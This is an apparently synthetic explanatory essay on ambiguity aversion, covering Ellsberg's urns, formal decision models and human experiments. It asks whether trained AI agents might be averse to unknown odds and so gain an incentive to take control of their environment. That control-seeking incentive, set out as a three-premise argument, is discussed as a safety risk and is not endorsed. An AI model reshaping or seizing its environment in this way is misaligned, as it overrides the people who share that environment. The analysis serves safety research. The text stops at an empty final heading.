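# Ambiguity aversion in trained AI agents and its effect on the incentive to control the environment

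## Risk, ambiguity and the question about trained agents

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for gambles with known probabilities over otherwise similar gambles with unknown ones. Someone with this trait will bet on a coin they know to be fair but avoid a bent coin at the same stakes, whichever side they bet on. Economists and psychologists have studied the trait in people since the 1960s.

The same question arises about AI agents, which developers train to act in ways that score well on some measure of success. If training makes an agent averse to unknown probabilities, the agent may have a reason to make its surroundings more predictable, which it could do by taking control of them. This incentive would matter for AI safety because it could arise even in agents with harmless goals.

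### Knight and Keynes on unknown chances

The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty. The chance of rolling a six with a die is a risk in this sense because we can calculate it, and so is the chance that a house burns down, because an insurer can count fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no group of similar cases to count, because the situation is nearly unique. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for cases like this. Decision theorists now usually call it ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and use "risk" when the probabilities are known but the outcome is not.

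*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives two answers to whether the difference affects what people do, and they are hard to reconcile. Knight imagines a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each, and concludes that the man would have to bet as if the chances were equal. But Knight also holds that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself.

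In the same year, the British economist John Maynard Keynes compared two urns in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. Keynes put the probability of drawing white at one half for both, but thought the estimate had more "weight" for the urn with known contents because it rests on more relevant evidence. He found it plausible that weight should count in choosing what to do, but he could not think of a clear example and doubted that the idea had much practical importance.

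### Ellsberg's two urns

Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black. The other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, anywhere from 0 to 100 red. You win $100 if you draw the winning color and nothing otherwise. Ellsberg asked which urn you would rather draw from if red wins, and which if black wins.

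Most people who heard the question had no preference between the colors, but preferred the known urn both times. Suppose such a person has some probability *p* that a ball from the unknown urn is red. Then:

1. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red means that 0.5 > *p*.
2. Preferring the known urn for a bet on black means that 0.5 > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 0.5.
3. No number is both below and above 0.5.

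The contradiction requires both choices, because someone who picks the known urn only when betting on red may simply suspect that the other urn is mostly black.

Ellsberg was challenging subjective expected utility, the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. In Savage's theory, a rational person acts as if they hold a single prior, meaning one assignment of probabilities made before seeing the evidence, and chooses the option with the highest average utility under it. Someone who makes Ellsberg's pair of choices cannot be maximizing average utility under any single prior.

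The evidence in 1961 was informal. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) recounts that Ellsberg put the bets to economists and statisticians at seminars, looking for people who would stand by their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms. Savage was one of them. A minority preferred the *unknown* urn for both colors, which fits no single probability either, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable than the majority. Experimenters have since documented the majority pattern many times (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026), though how common it is depends a good deal on the bet.

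A narrower version of the choice is easier to calculate with. One urn still has a known 0.5 chance of red, and the other has a chance of either 0.3 or 0.7. Drawing red pays 100. We will call this the standard bet.

### Why risk aversion does not explain the choice

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. Someone who would take 40 for certain over an even chance of 100 is risk averse. Economists usually represent this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the payoff grows, such as its square root.

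For an agent with that utility function, the known urn has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as a sure 25. If the agent has a single prior that makes 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely for the other urn, the expected utility of that urn is half of 0.3 × 10 plus half of 0.7 × 10, which is also 5. Risk aversion halves the value of both urns, from 50 to 25, but gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The two urns are equally valuable under any utility function, because each bet has the same two possible payoffs and the same average chance of the better one. Such an agent is ambiguity neutral, meaning that it treats an unknown probability exactly like a known one equal to its average estimate.

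Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that a bet on the unknown urn has the same variance as a bet on the known one, although many people feel that its payoff must be more variable. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and suppose the chance of red is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in either case, and uncertainty about which chance is the true one adds 0.04. The total is 0.25, the same as for a bet with a known chance of 0.5. Whelan reports that this tends to surprise people, and suggests that some apparent ambiguity aversion may be a mistake about variance. This matters for trained agents too, because training might remove a mistake but leave a settled preference unchanged.

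The result covers a single win-or-lose draw. If the agent instead draws ten times from the same urn, replacing the ball each time and always betting on red, the number of wins has a variance of 2.5 with the known urn and 6.1 with the unknown one, because the unknown share of red balls affects all ten draws in the same way. An agent with a single prior that is merely risk-averse would then prefer the known urn. Trained agents often act many times in the same environment, so researchers who ignore this when designing a test could easily mistake risk aversion for ambiguity aversion.

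An agent can also have either trait without the other. One that would pay 50 for the known urn in the standard bet but only 40 for the unknown one, whichever color wins, is ambiguity averse but not risk averse. One that would pay 25 for each is risk averse but ambiguity neutral. This difference matters for safety proposals. *Risk-Averse AIs*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, recommends training AIs to be risk averse, partly because people could then often pay them not to rebel. No part of its argument for risk aversion automatically applies to ambiguity aversion.

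### What a trained agent is

A trained agent is a program that acts according to a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. Programmers choose a reward, a number that scores how well the agent has done, and a distribution of training tasks, the mix of situations in which it practices. An automatic procedure then adjusts the policy to earn more reward on that mix, so programmers don't write the policy by hand. When we say that such an agent "prefers" an urn, we mean only that its policy reliably leads it to pick that urn.

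*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an agent that plays text puzzles in which one to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit of a room. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, say a key and a hammer. The reward is 1 if the agent gets out within a limited number of steps. In the normal version, the key opens the chest 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed version, the key never works and the hammer does. Every failed attempt looks the same, so a failure with the key might mean bad luck or the changed version.

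To a newcomer, the chance that the key works is ambiguous, but training can turn that ambiguity into something close to ordinary risk. Suppose that one training game in ten is of the changed kind and that attempts with the key succeed or fail independently. The probability that the world has changed is about 0.36 after one failure and about 0.74 after a second. A good policy would therefore try the key again after the first failure and pick up the hammer after the second. The agent doesn't need to be told these numbers, because reward favors policies that act as if they were based on them.

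In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes those that led to high reward more likely. An agent trained this way from scratch learns only from its tasks and its reward. A language model first learns to predict human text. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it has learned. Developers often apply reinforcement learning afterwards. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), which uses "ambiguity" in another sense, points out that reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen behavior that the model actually samples. Habits learned from text therefore affect what reward can later strengthen. Since people wrote the text, a language model could acquire a human-like attitude to unknown probabilities that no reward ever favored.

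### The argument in three premises

The worry about control can now take the form of an argument:

1. Trained agents are ambiguity averse.
2. Ambiguity-averse agents will pay to remove ambiguity.
3. Control of the environment is an attractive way to remove it.

If all three premises hold, trained agents have an incentive to control their environments that comes from their attitude to unknown probabilities, in addition to any incentive their goals give them. Each premise could hold for some agents and situations but not others.

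We can test whether a trained agent is ambiguity averse by using its choices to measure its matching probabilities for red and black. These are the known chances of winning that the agent treats as exactly as good as a bet on each color from the unknown urn. They add up to 1 if the agent is ambiguity neutral and to less than 1 if it is ambiguity averse, as with 0.42 and 0.42. Most of the language models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) nearly always chose a known 50/50 urn over an unknown one, which is suggestive evidence of ambiguity aversion. The puzzle game gives a reason to doubt that trained agents are ambiguity averse, since training there rewards an agent for turning unknown chances into good estimates. Suspicion can also look like ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg noted that a subject might wonder whether the experimenter had rigged the urn, and an agent whose training included many rigged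 games could reasonably avoid unknown urns without disliking ambiguity itself.

For a simple swap, it is nearly true by definition that ambiguity-averse agents will give up something to remove ambiguity. The agent that values the known urn at 50 and the unknown one at 40 should give up any amount below 10 to exchange them. Formal models of ambiguity aversion differ on how large that gap is and what produces it. The premise is less certain when the agent has other options. If it can decline the bet and do something equally good with known odds, it doesn't need to give up anything to avoid the ambiguity. Partial information may also help little. When Ellsberg supposed that people had seen a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn, their reluctance to bet on it fell only somewhat.

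Paying for information doesn't show that an agent is ambiguity averse either. Suppose an ambiguity-neutral, risk-neutral agent can choose its color in the standard bet. Knowing whether the chance of red is 0.3 or 0.7 lets it pick the more likely color and win with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the information is worth 20 to it.

The premise about control has the most alternatives to rule out. Knight listed control of the future as one of several ways to reduce uncertainty, along with better prediction, pooling many cases, leaving uncertain ventures to people better placed to bear them, spreading losses, and choosing activities that involve less uncertainty. Control would have to take fewer resources or be more reliable than these. Its results would also have to be less ambiguous than those of leaving the environment alone, and an agent may know less about the effects of interfering.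 In support of the premise, Sotala proposes in *Simplifying the environment* (2016) that many different goals give agents a reason to simplify their surroundings, and that human intolerance of ambiguity may be an adaptation for doing so.

### Learning about an environment and controlling it

Learning and control can both remove ambiguity, and they are easy to confuse. Knight thought them closely related because the main practical use of knowledge is control. *Why Alignment Risk Might Peak Before ASI*, a forum post about advanced AI, also treats predicting the environment better and controlling it as alternative ways for an intelligent system to reduce the variance it faces.

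The standard bet illustrates the difference between learning about an environment and controlling it. Suppose an agent draws ten balls from the unknown urn, replacing each, and sees seven reds. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, the odds that the chance of red is 0.7 are now about 30 to 1. The agent has learned about the urn without changing it. An agent that empties the urn and refills it with equal numbers of red and black balls has controlled it. This agent may never find out what the urn contained, and no longer needs to. The difference matters a lot to people who share an environment with an AI agent, because an agent that only learns can leave their choices as they were.

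Even an agent with no ambiguity aversion has a reason to control the urn if it wants the prize, because filling the urn entirely with red balls raises its chance of winning to 1. Refilling the urn half and half is a better test of ambiguity aversion, because it leaves the average chance at 0.5. Before a single draw, an ambiguity-neutral agent that initially considered 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely chances of winning would pay nothing for this refill, while an ambiguity-averse one would pay something. The argument depends on ambiguity-averse agents being willing to pay more for control than ambiguity-neutral agents with the same goal.

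## Formal models of ambiguity aversion and how they differ from risk aversion

Economists have proposed several decision rules that reproduce Ellsberg's pattern of choices. In the simplest of them, the agent first calculates what a bet would be worth under each probability of winning that it considers possible, then combines these values into one. Risk aversion affects the first step and ambiguity aversion the second.

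For an agent whose utility is the money it wins in the standard bet, betting on red from the unknown urn is worth 30 if the chance of red is 0.3 and 70 if the chance is 0.7. An ambiguity-neutral agent that considers the two chances equally likely averages these values to get 50, so it values both urns the same. An ambiguity-averse agent starts from the same two values but doesn't take a plain average.

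### Looking at the worst case

The best-known alternative to averaging comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that a journal published in 1989. They suggest that someone facing the unknown urn has too little information to form one prior. The person instead holds a set of priors, and judges each bet by whichever prior in the set is least favorable to it. The value of a bet *f* is then

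V(*f*) = the minimum, over all priors *p* in the set C, of E_*p*[*u*(*f*)],

where *u* is the utility function and E_*p* is the average under *p*. The agent chooses the bet with the highest minimum, which gives the rule its name, maxmin expected utility. In the standard bet, the least favorable chance of red is 0.3, so the unknown urn is worth 30. If black wins instead, the least favorable chance of red is 0.7, and the bet is again worth 30. The known urn is still worth 50, because every prior in the set agrees about it.

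Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that an agent follows this rule exactly when its choices meet a short list of conditions. Under one of them, uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two bets must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the chance of red is 0.3, the agent wins with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, and the same holds if the chance is 0.7. The mixture is therefore worth 50, although each bet alone is worth only 30. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, trace this hedge to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who described it in 1961.

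A further condition says that mixing two bets with the same known lottery never reverses the agent's preference between them. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with *any* third bet, whether or not its odds are known. This stronger requirement leaves no room for hedging, and Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped it.

A less extreme rule also puts some weight on the best case. With 0.75 on the worst case and 0.25 on the best, the unknown urn is worth 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40. Siniscalchi's encyclopedia entry *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* uses α for the weight on the worst case. Other authors use α for the weight on the best case, so an α of 0.75 gives a value of 60, which implies a taste for ambiguity.

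It is hard to tell from such values how much ambiguity an agent perceives and how much it dislikes it. An agent that values the unknown urn at 40 might consider chances from 0.3 to 0.7 possible and put a weight of 0.75 on the worst. Or it might consider only chances from 0.4 to 0.6 possible and put all the weight on the worst. In both cases, it would also value the bet on black at 40. A tester could work out the weight only if they knew from some other source which chances the agent considers possible.

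### Averaging with a concave function

This problem was a large part of why Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji wrote *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). In an earlier draft, they pointed out that maxmin can be read in two ways, both unattractive. If the set of priors represents only what the agent believes, then every agent has the most extreme possible attitude to ambiguity. If the set also reflects attitude, then a larger set could mean worse information, more caution or both.

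Their smooth model gives the agent a belief μ about which probability model is the right one, and a function φ that it applies to the expected utility under each model before averaging:

V(*f*) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[*u*(*f*)] ) ],

where π stands for a possible model. In the standard bet there are two models, and μ gives each a half. Let φ be the square root. The agent takes √30 ≈ 5.48 and √70 ≈ 8.37 and averages them to get 6.92. A sure amount of about 47.9 has the same square root, so the unknown urn is worth about 47.9 and the agent would give up about 2.1 to swap it for the known one.

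The value falls below 50 because φ is concave, which means that going down from 50 to 30 lowers φ by more than going up from 50 to 70 raises it. If φ is a straight line, the value is 50 and the agent is ambiguity-neutral. Aversion grows stronger as φ curves more sharply. Klibanoff and colleagues single out φ(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*), where α is now a coefficient of ambiguity aversion that stays constant as the stakes rise. The unknown urn is worth 46.1 when α is 0.02, 36.7 when α is 0.1, and 30.7 when α is 1. As α grows without limit, the value approaches 30, so maxmin over the same two models is the limiting case of the smooth model.

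The smooth model also takes account of the expected payoffs between the best and worst. In an example from the draft, one bet pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on which of four states occurs, and another pays 1, 1, 4 or 4. The agent considers four models possible, each of which gives one state a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1. The first bet then has an expected payoff of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 or 3.4, depending on the model. The second has an expected payoff of 1.6 under two of the models and 3.4 under the other two. Maxmin and its weighted version, with any weight, rate the bets equally. An agent with a concave φ and equal belief in the four models prefers the first bet, because its expected payoff depends less on which model is true. This preference seems closer to what people mean by disliking ambiguity.

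In principle, μ describes how much ambiguity the agent perceives and φ describes how much it dislikes it. To measure μ, a tester needs the agent's choices between bets on which model is true, such as a bet that the chance of red in the unknown urn is 0.7. Opening the urn settles that bet, but it is less clear how to settle a bet on the true probability of a recession. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that other events can stand in for the models, such as which of several disagreeing experts is the best informed. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from conditions on ordinary choices and study the case in which the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities.

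The economist Larry Epstein challenged the separation in 2010 with Ellsberg-style thought experiments. A reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, argues that the model handles them without difficulty. The dispute should matter less for trained agents than for investors, because a tester who builds the agent's environment can look up which model is true and pay out on bets about it.

### The same square root in two places

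In the smooth example, the agent applied a square root to expected payoffs. A risk-averse agent can instead apply it to the payoffs themselves. With square-root utility and a linear φ, both urns are worth 25, as calculated earlier. If utility equals money and φ is a square root, the known urn is worth 50 and the unknown one 47.9. Square-root utility therefore lowers the value of both urns equally, while a square-root φ lowers only the value of the urn whose chances are unknown.

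An agent can be averse to both risk and ambiguity. With square-root utility, a win has a utility of 10, so the unknown urn has an expected utility of 3 or 7. Applying a square-root φ to these and averaging gives the equivalent of a utility of 4.79, or about 23.0 in money, while the agent values the known urn at 25. Klibanoff and colleagues interpret such an agent as more cautious about its own guesses than about known odds. It might give an expert a 20 percent chance of being right but trust that figure much less than a 20 percent chance in a lottery.

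The two traits can push an agent in opposite directions. The draft describes an investor who splits a dollar between two assets. The first either triples the money or returns it unchanged, each with a known probability of one half. The second either doubles the money or returns it unchanged, but the investor doesn't know whether the chance of doubling is one quarter or three quarters. An investor with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and no ambiguity aversion puts 48 cents into the first asset. Raising risk aversion to 200 cuts this to 33 cents, because the first asset's returns vary more. Raising ambiguity aversion from 0 to 200 while keeping risk aversion at 2 increases the amount in the first asset to 64 cents.

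An observer who didn't know about ambiguity aversion would infer from the 64 cents that the investor was less risk-averse than it was. When the alternative is a safe asset, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion both push the investor toward safety, so the observer would overestimate its risk aversion instead. A test that only offers a trained agent a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with unknown odds therefore can't show which trait is causing its choices.

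### Weights that don't add up to one

David Schmeidler took another approach in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). In his model, Choquet expected utility, the agent has a single measure of how likely each event is, called a capacity, which needn't add up the way probabilities do. For the unknown urn, a capacity might give red 0.3, black 0.3, and "red or black" 1.

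To value a bet, the agent starts with the amount it will get whatever happens, then adds each improvement multiplied by the capacity of the event that brings it. If the bet pays 100 on red and nothing on black, the value is 0 + 100 × 0.3 = 30. If it pays 100 on red and 20 on black, the value is 20 + 80 × 0.3 = 44. Swapping the two payoffs leaves the value at 44. In effect, red has a weight of 0.3 when it is the good outcome and 0.7 when it is the bad one, because the 0.4 assigned to neither color is always added to the weight of the worse outcome.

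Maxmin gives the same numbers for chances between 0.3 and 0.7. Siniscalchi explains that a Choquet agent is ambiguity averse when its capacity is convex, which means that *v*(E or F) + *v*(E and F) is always at least *v*(E) + *v*(F). Every such agent also follows the maxmin rule, using the set of all probabilities that give each event at least its capacity, which is why the numbers agree. The converse fails because some sets of priors don't correspond to any convex capacity. Like maxmin, Choquet expected utility doesn't separate the amount of ambiguity from the agent's aversion to it. A capacity of 0.4 for each color could reflect moderate ambiguity and strong aversion, or strong ambiguity and moderate aversion.

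### Distrust of a best guess

An agent may have a definite best guess about the probabilities and still not fully trust it. Economists model this by imagining an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent but has to pay for doing so. In the variational preferences that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, the value of a bet is

V(*f*) = the minimum, over all *p*, of E_*p*[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*p*),

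where *c*(*p*) is the cost to the opponent of choosing *p*. Suppose an even belief in 0.3 and 0.7 costs nothing, certainty of 0.3 costs 12, and beliefs in between cost a proportionate amount. The opponent does best by paying 12 to bring the expected payoff down from 50 to 30, so the bet is worth 42.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that this formula includes both maxmin and ordinary expected utility as special cases. If the penalty is zero for every prior in some set and infinite for all others, the agent follows maxmin. If the penalty is finite for only one prior, the agent maximizes expected utility. Because the penalties can be chosen so freely, low ones could mean that the agent perceives a lot of ambiguity or that it strongly dislikes a little, and the model doesn't distinguish the two.

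Multiplier preferences, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for problems where a policymaker can't be sure of a model, set the penalty on a probability distribution *p* to θ × R(*p* ‖ *q*). Here *q* is the best guess and R is relative entropy, the average under *p* of log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as they move apart. A high θ penalizes departures from *q* heavily and so represents trust in the best guess.

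If θ = 50 and the best guess is that 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely, the opponent raises the weight on 0.3 from 0.5 to 0.69. This lowers the expected payoff to 42.4, and adding the penalty of 3.7 for changing the weights makes the unknown urn worth 46.1. The smooth model gives the same value with an exponential φ and α = 1/θ = 0.02. The two formulas always agree in this way when the opponent can change only the beliefs about which model is true.

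But the answer depends heavily on what the opponent may change. Suppose it can alter the chance of the draw itself, starting from a best guess of 0.5, with the same penalty for both urns. Then with θ = 50 each urn is worth 28.3, and the agent has no reason to prefer the known one. Strzalecki notes that if none of the chances are given as known, a multiplier agent ranks bets as an expected utility agent with a more risk-averse utility function would. In this example the function is −e^(−*x*/50), and choices among such bets could not show which kind of agent is making them.

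Ellsberg's pattern returns if the opponent cannot distort known chances. Strzalecki models Ellsberg's urns this way, treating the known urn as a lottery with fixed odds and letting the opponent distort only the odds of the draw from the unknown urn. With θ = 50, the known urn is then worth 50 and the unknown one 28.3. The entropy penalty therefore produces ambiguity aversion only if the agent also treats known and unknown chances differently.

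*Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) builds the distinction between risk and ambiguity into worst-case calculations for finance. In its example, a manager has plenty of data on losses from ordinary property insurance but very little on a certain stock. The manager takes the worst case only over models that agree about the insurance losses, and so values the insurance at its ordinary average and only the stock pessimistically. A trained agent that was equally pessimistic about both would look risk averse to an observer.

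Strzalecki also shows how to measure θ. The tester first finds the sure amount that the agent values as much as a bet on the known urn, which gives the curvature of its utility, and then the sure amount for the unknown urn, which gives θ. If those amounts are 50 and 46.1, θ is 50 when the opponent can change only the beliefs about the urn's contents, but about 320 when it can change the draw. Values of θ from different tests are comparable only if the tests make the same assumption. Although the model separates out the agent's best guess, it doesn't separate ambiguity from ambiguity aversion, because a low θ may mean either that the agent has little evidence for that guess or that it is very cautious.

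### What happens as evidence comes in

After seven reds in ten draws from the unknown urn, as in the earlier example, an ambiguity-neutral agent raises its value for the bet on red to 68.7. The agent with the square-root φ revises μ by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, and values the bet at 68.4. It is as averse to ambiguity as before, but the difference between the two agents' values has shrunk from 2.1 to about 0.3 because less ambiguity remains. *Second-Order Representations* (Evren, 2024) characterizes a broad class of agents that learn this way, including those described by the smooth model.

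With maxmin, the result depends on how the agent updates a set of priors. Theorists have proposed several rules, but the two described here are not sensible ways to learn about an urn. Siniscalchi describes one in which the agent updates each prior separately. Suppose the set holds just two priors, one that puts all its probability on a 0.3 chance of red and another that puts it all on 0.7. Evidence cannot change either prior, so the agent still values the bet at 30 after seven reds in ten draws, and even after seven thousand in ten thousand. Another rule keeps only the priors that made the evidence most likely. An agent using it would raise its valuation from 30 to 70 after a single red ball.

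The trouble comes partly from the choice of priors. Suppose instead that each prior in the set allows for both chances, and that the probability the priors give to 0.7 ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The bet on red is worth 34 at first. Updating each prior separately raises its value to 60.7 after seven reds in ten draws, and to 69.6 after fourteen in twenty. So a maxmin agent can learn about as well as any other agent if each of its priors allows for both chances. The same is true of the weighted rule, which uses the same set. Choquet agents need a rule for updating capacities, and Siniscalchi warns that updating under either model can reverse an agent's earlier preference between two bets.

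A multiplier agent can remain averse to ambiguity however many draws it sees, if the opponent can change the draw itself. If the opponent can change only the beliefs about the urn's contents, the aversion fades much as it does in the smooth model. Suppose the opponent can change the draw, and after many draws the agent's best guess of the chance of red has settled at 0.7 while θ is still 50. The agent values the bet on red at 46.5, against 70 for an urn with a known chance of 0.7. More data makes no difference unless θ rises too. For variational preferences in general, whether the aversion fades likewise depends on whether the costs change with the evidence.

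This difference matters for the argument about control because an agent whose aversion fades with evidence can remove most ambiguity by watching its environment for a while. Watching isn't enough for an agent whose distrust persists however much data it sees, so changing the environment becomes relatively more attractive.

### Swapping the winning color

An agent with a single, pessimistic belief can look ambiguity averse. If it thinks the chance of red is 0.4, it values the bet on red at 40. The ambiguity-averse agent that puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case also values the bet at 40, and both agents prefer the known urn. Their choices differ if a bet on the same urn pays on black instead. The agent with the single belief must think the chance of black is 0.6, so it values the new bet at 60 and prefers the unknown urn. The ambiguity-averse agent again values the new bet at 40.

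Klibanoff and colleagues use a general form of this test to define ambiguity. They call an event ambiguous if the agent would rather bet on some event with a known chance, and would also rather bet *against* that known-chance event than against the ambiguous one. An event is also ambiguous if the agent prefers it to the known-chance event in both bets.

Matching probabilities summarize the result of the swap in one number. The table gives values in money and the sum of the matching probabilities for red and black.

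| Agent | Known urn | Unknown urn, red wins | Unknown urn, black wins | Sum of matching probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity neutral | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Single belief that red has a chance of 0.4 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| Square-root utility, ambiguity neutral | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Maxmin | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Weight of 0.75 on the worst case | 50 | 40 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Smooth, square-root φ | 50 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 0.96 |
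| Square-root utility and square-root φ | 25 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 0.96 |

Risk aversion changes the money values in the last row but not the sum, because a matching probability compares one chance of winning 100 with another. Counting how often an agent picks the known urn doesn't measure how strong its ambiguity aversion is. Both the maxmin agent and the smooth agent in the table would pick that urn every time, but the maxmin agent would give up as much as 20 for the swap and the smooth agent only about 2.

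Kuzmics and colleagues describe a version of Ellsberg's test that needs one choice instead of two. The known urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the unknown urn holds green and yellow balls. The agent may bet on white, green or yellow. If the agent has understood the options, no single belief can explain a bet on white, because green and yellow can't both have a chance of 0.49 or less.

Both versions assume that the contents of the urn don't depend on the bet. If an agent believes that someone fills the urn after hearing its choice, it can give red a probability of 0.4 when it bets on red, and black a probability of 0.4 when it bets on black. Its matching probabilities then add up to 0.8, even though it isn't averse to ambiguity. To rule this out, a tester has to fix the contents before the agent chooses and make sure the agent knows this has been done.

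## What people do when probabilities are unknown

The formal models describe how an ambiguity-averse agent would choose, but only experiments can show how many real agents choose that way, and why. Most of the evidence comes from people. The causes of people's aversion to unknown odds matter most for the argument about AI, because some could also arise in a trained program and others probably couldn't.

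### How common ambiguity aversion is

Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected the results of 40 experiments with Ellsberg's urns, or 39 in the version published a year later. On average, 56.6 percent of subjects counted as ambiguity averse. The figures for individual studies ranged from 8 to 93 percent, but leaving out the five highest and five lowest hardly changes the average.

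Part of the total comes from people who consider the two urns equally good and pick the known urn just to break the tie. Experimenters can avoid this by making the unknown urn slightly more rewarding, or by asking people to put a price on each bet. In the studies that checked for a strict preference in such ways, the average was 51.2 percent.

Oechssler and Roomets also ran an experiment without ties. Their urn held 30 marbles, of which either 9 or 11 were green and the rest were yellow or blue in an unknown mix. With 9 green marbles, an ambiguity-neutral person expects 10.5 of each other color and should bet on one of those, so a bet on green suggests ambiguity aversion. With 11 green marbles, a bet on another color suggests a taste for ambiguity. Each student made a single choice. About 40 percent bet on green when there were 9 green marbles, and about 25 percent bet on another color when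 there were 11.

### Measuring strength with matching probabilities

A matching probability shows whether and how much a person dislikes an ambiguous bet. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) measured it with a list of nine choices. Each choice was between the same ambiguous bet and a bet with a known chance of winning, which rose from 0.25 in the first choice to 0.65 in the last. Most people take the ambiguous bet at the top of such a list and switch to the known one further down. The matching probability is the midpoint between the known chances just before and just after the switch.

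In the standard bet, an ambiguity-neutral agent's matching probability is 0.5 and a maxmin agent's is 0.3. A single choice between the unknown urn and a known chance of 0.5 wouldn't show the size of this difference. Kocher and colleagues also measured people's attitudes to risk and found no significant correlation with their attitudes to ambiguity.

The method is only as precise as the steps in the list. *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* (Li, Fairley and Fenneman, 2024) used steps of 0.03 for a two-color urn. When the experimenter had filled the urn, 81 percent of the students had matching probabilities below 0.5, but the average was 0.46, so the typical sacrifice was small. The 81 percent may also overstate how common ambiguity aversion was, because it would include a neutral student who took the known urn in the 50/50 row and so scored 0.485.

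### Unlikely gains and losses

Ellsberg's examples involve a moderate chance of winning something. *Ambiguity Attitudes*, a 2015 review by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, covers a wider range of bets. In the studies it reviews, people usually avoid ambiguity when a gain is moderately likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is moderately likely.

Kocher and colleagues tested this pattern on more than 500 people, each of whom saw only one kind of bet. The bets offered either a gain or a loss of 20 euros, with a chance of one half (using two colors) or one tenth (using ten). Some people instead faced bets that could either win or lose 10 euros. People were ambiguity averse only for moderately likely gains. For every other kind of bet, they were neutral or preferred the ambiguous option, even for unlikely losses, where earlier studies had pointed to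 aversion.

The students tested by Li and colleagues also bet on an urn with ten colors. For a bet on one color, an ambiguity-neutral person's matching probability would be 0.1, but the students' average was 0.26 when the experimenter had filled the urn. For a bet on nine colors, it was 0.73 instead of 0.9. A bet on nine colors is in effect a bet against the tenth, so an ambiguity-neutral person's two matching probabilities should add up to 1. The students' averages add up to 0.99, and for the other three ways of filling the urn the sum is between 0.95 and 1.01. The students thus showed little general dislike of ambiguity on these bets. They mostly pulled unfamiliar chances toward the middle, which made them seem to like ambiguity when betting on one color and dislike it when betting on nine.

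A trained agent could easily show the same pattern. When it has little evidence about a probability, a sensible estimate lies between what it has seen and what was typical in training, which raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. An agent with the human pattern would give up some reward to remove the ambiguity from a likely gain, but also to keep the ambiguity in an unlikely one. Its incentive to make its surroundings predictable would therefore depend on which outcomes were at stake.

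### Repeated choices by the same person

In most of these experiments, each person answers only a few questions. *Ever since Ellsberg* analyzes richer data, in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at changing prices. Each asset paid out in one of three states of the world. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to two thirds.

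Ellsberg's pattern can show up here too. Suppose someone buys more of the asset with known odds than of the cheaper of the two ambiguous assets, although the known one costs more. If the prices of the ambiguous assets then swap and the person again buys more of the known asset than of the cheaper ambiguous one, no single prior explains both purchases. Each ambiguous state would need a probability below one third, but the two probabilities must sum to two thirds.

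The analysis scores each person on every theory by how much of their budget they would be wasting if the theory were true. A score of 0.9 means they would be wasting up to 10 percent. In total, 28.6 percent of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities. The scores were very similar in an experiment where people knew all three probabilities, so unknown probabilities didn't make choices less consistent with expected utility overall.

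A rule that weights the worst and best cases better explained the choices of 42.9 percent of the subjects, while rules based on a single, equal set of probabilities did better for 44.8 percent. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half, the neutral value. This suggests that the average person is mildly ambiguity averse and that many people aren't averse at all. Human behavior therefore gives little reason to expect anything as extreme as maxmin in a trained agent, even one that has learned to choose as people do.

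### Comparison with a better-known option

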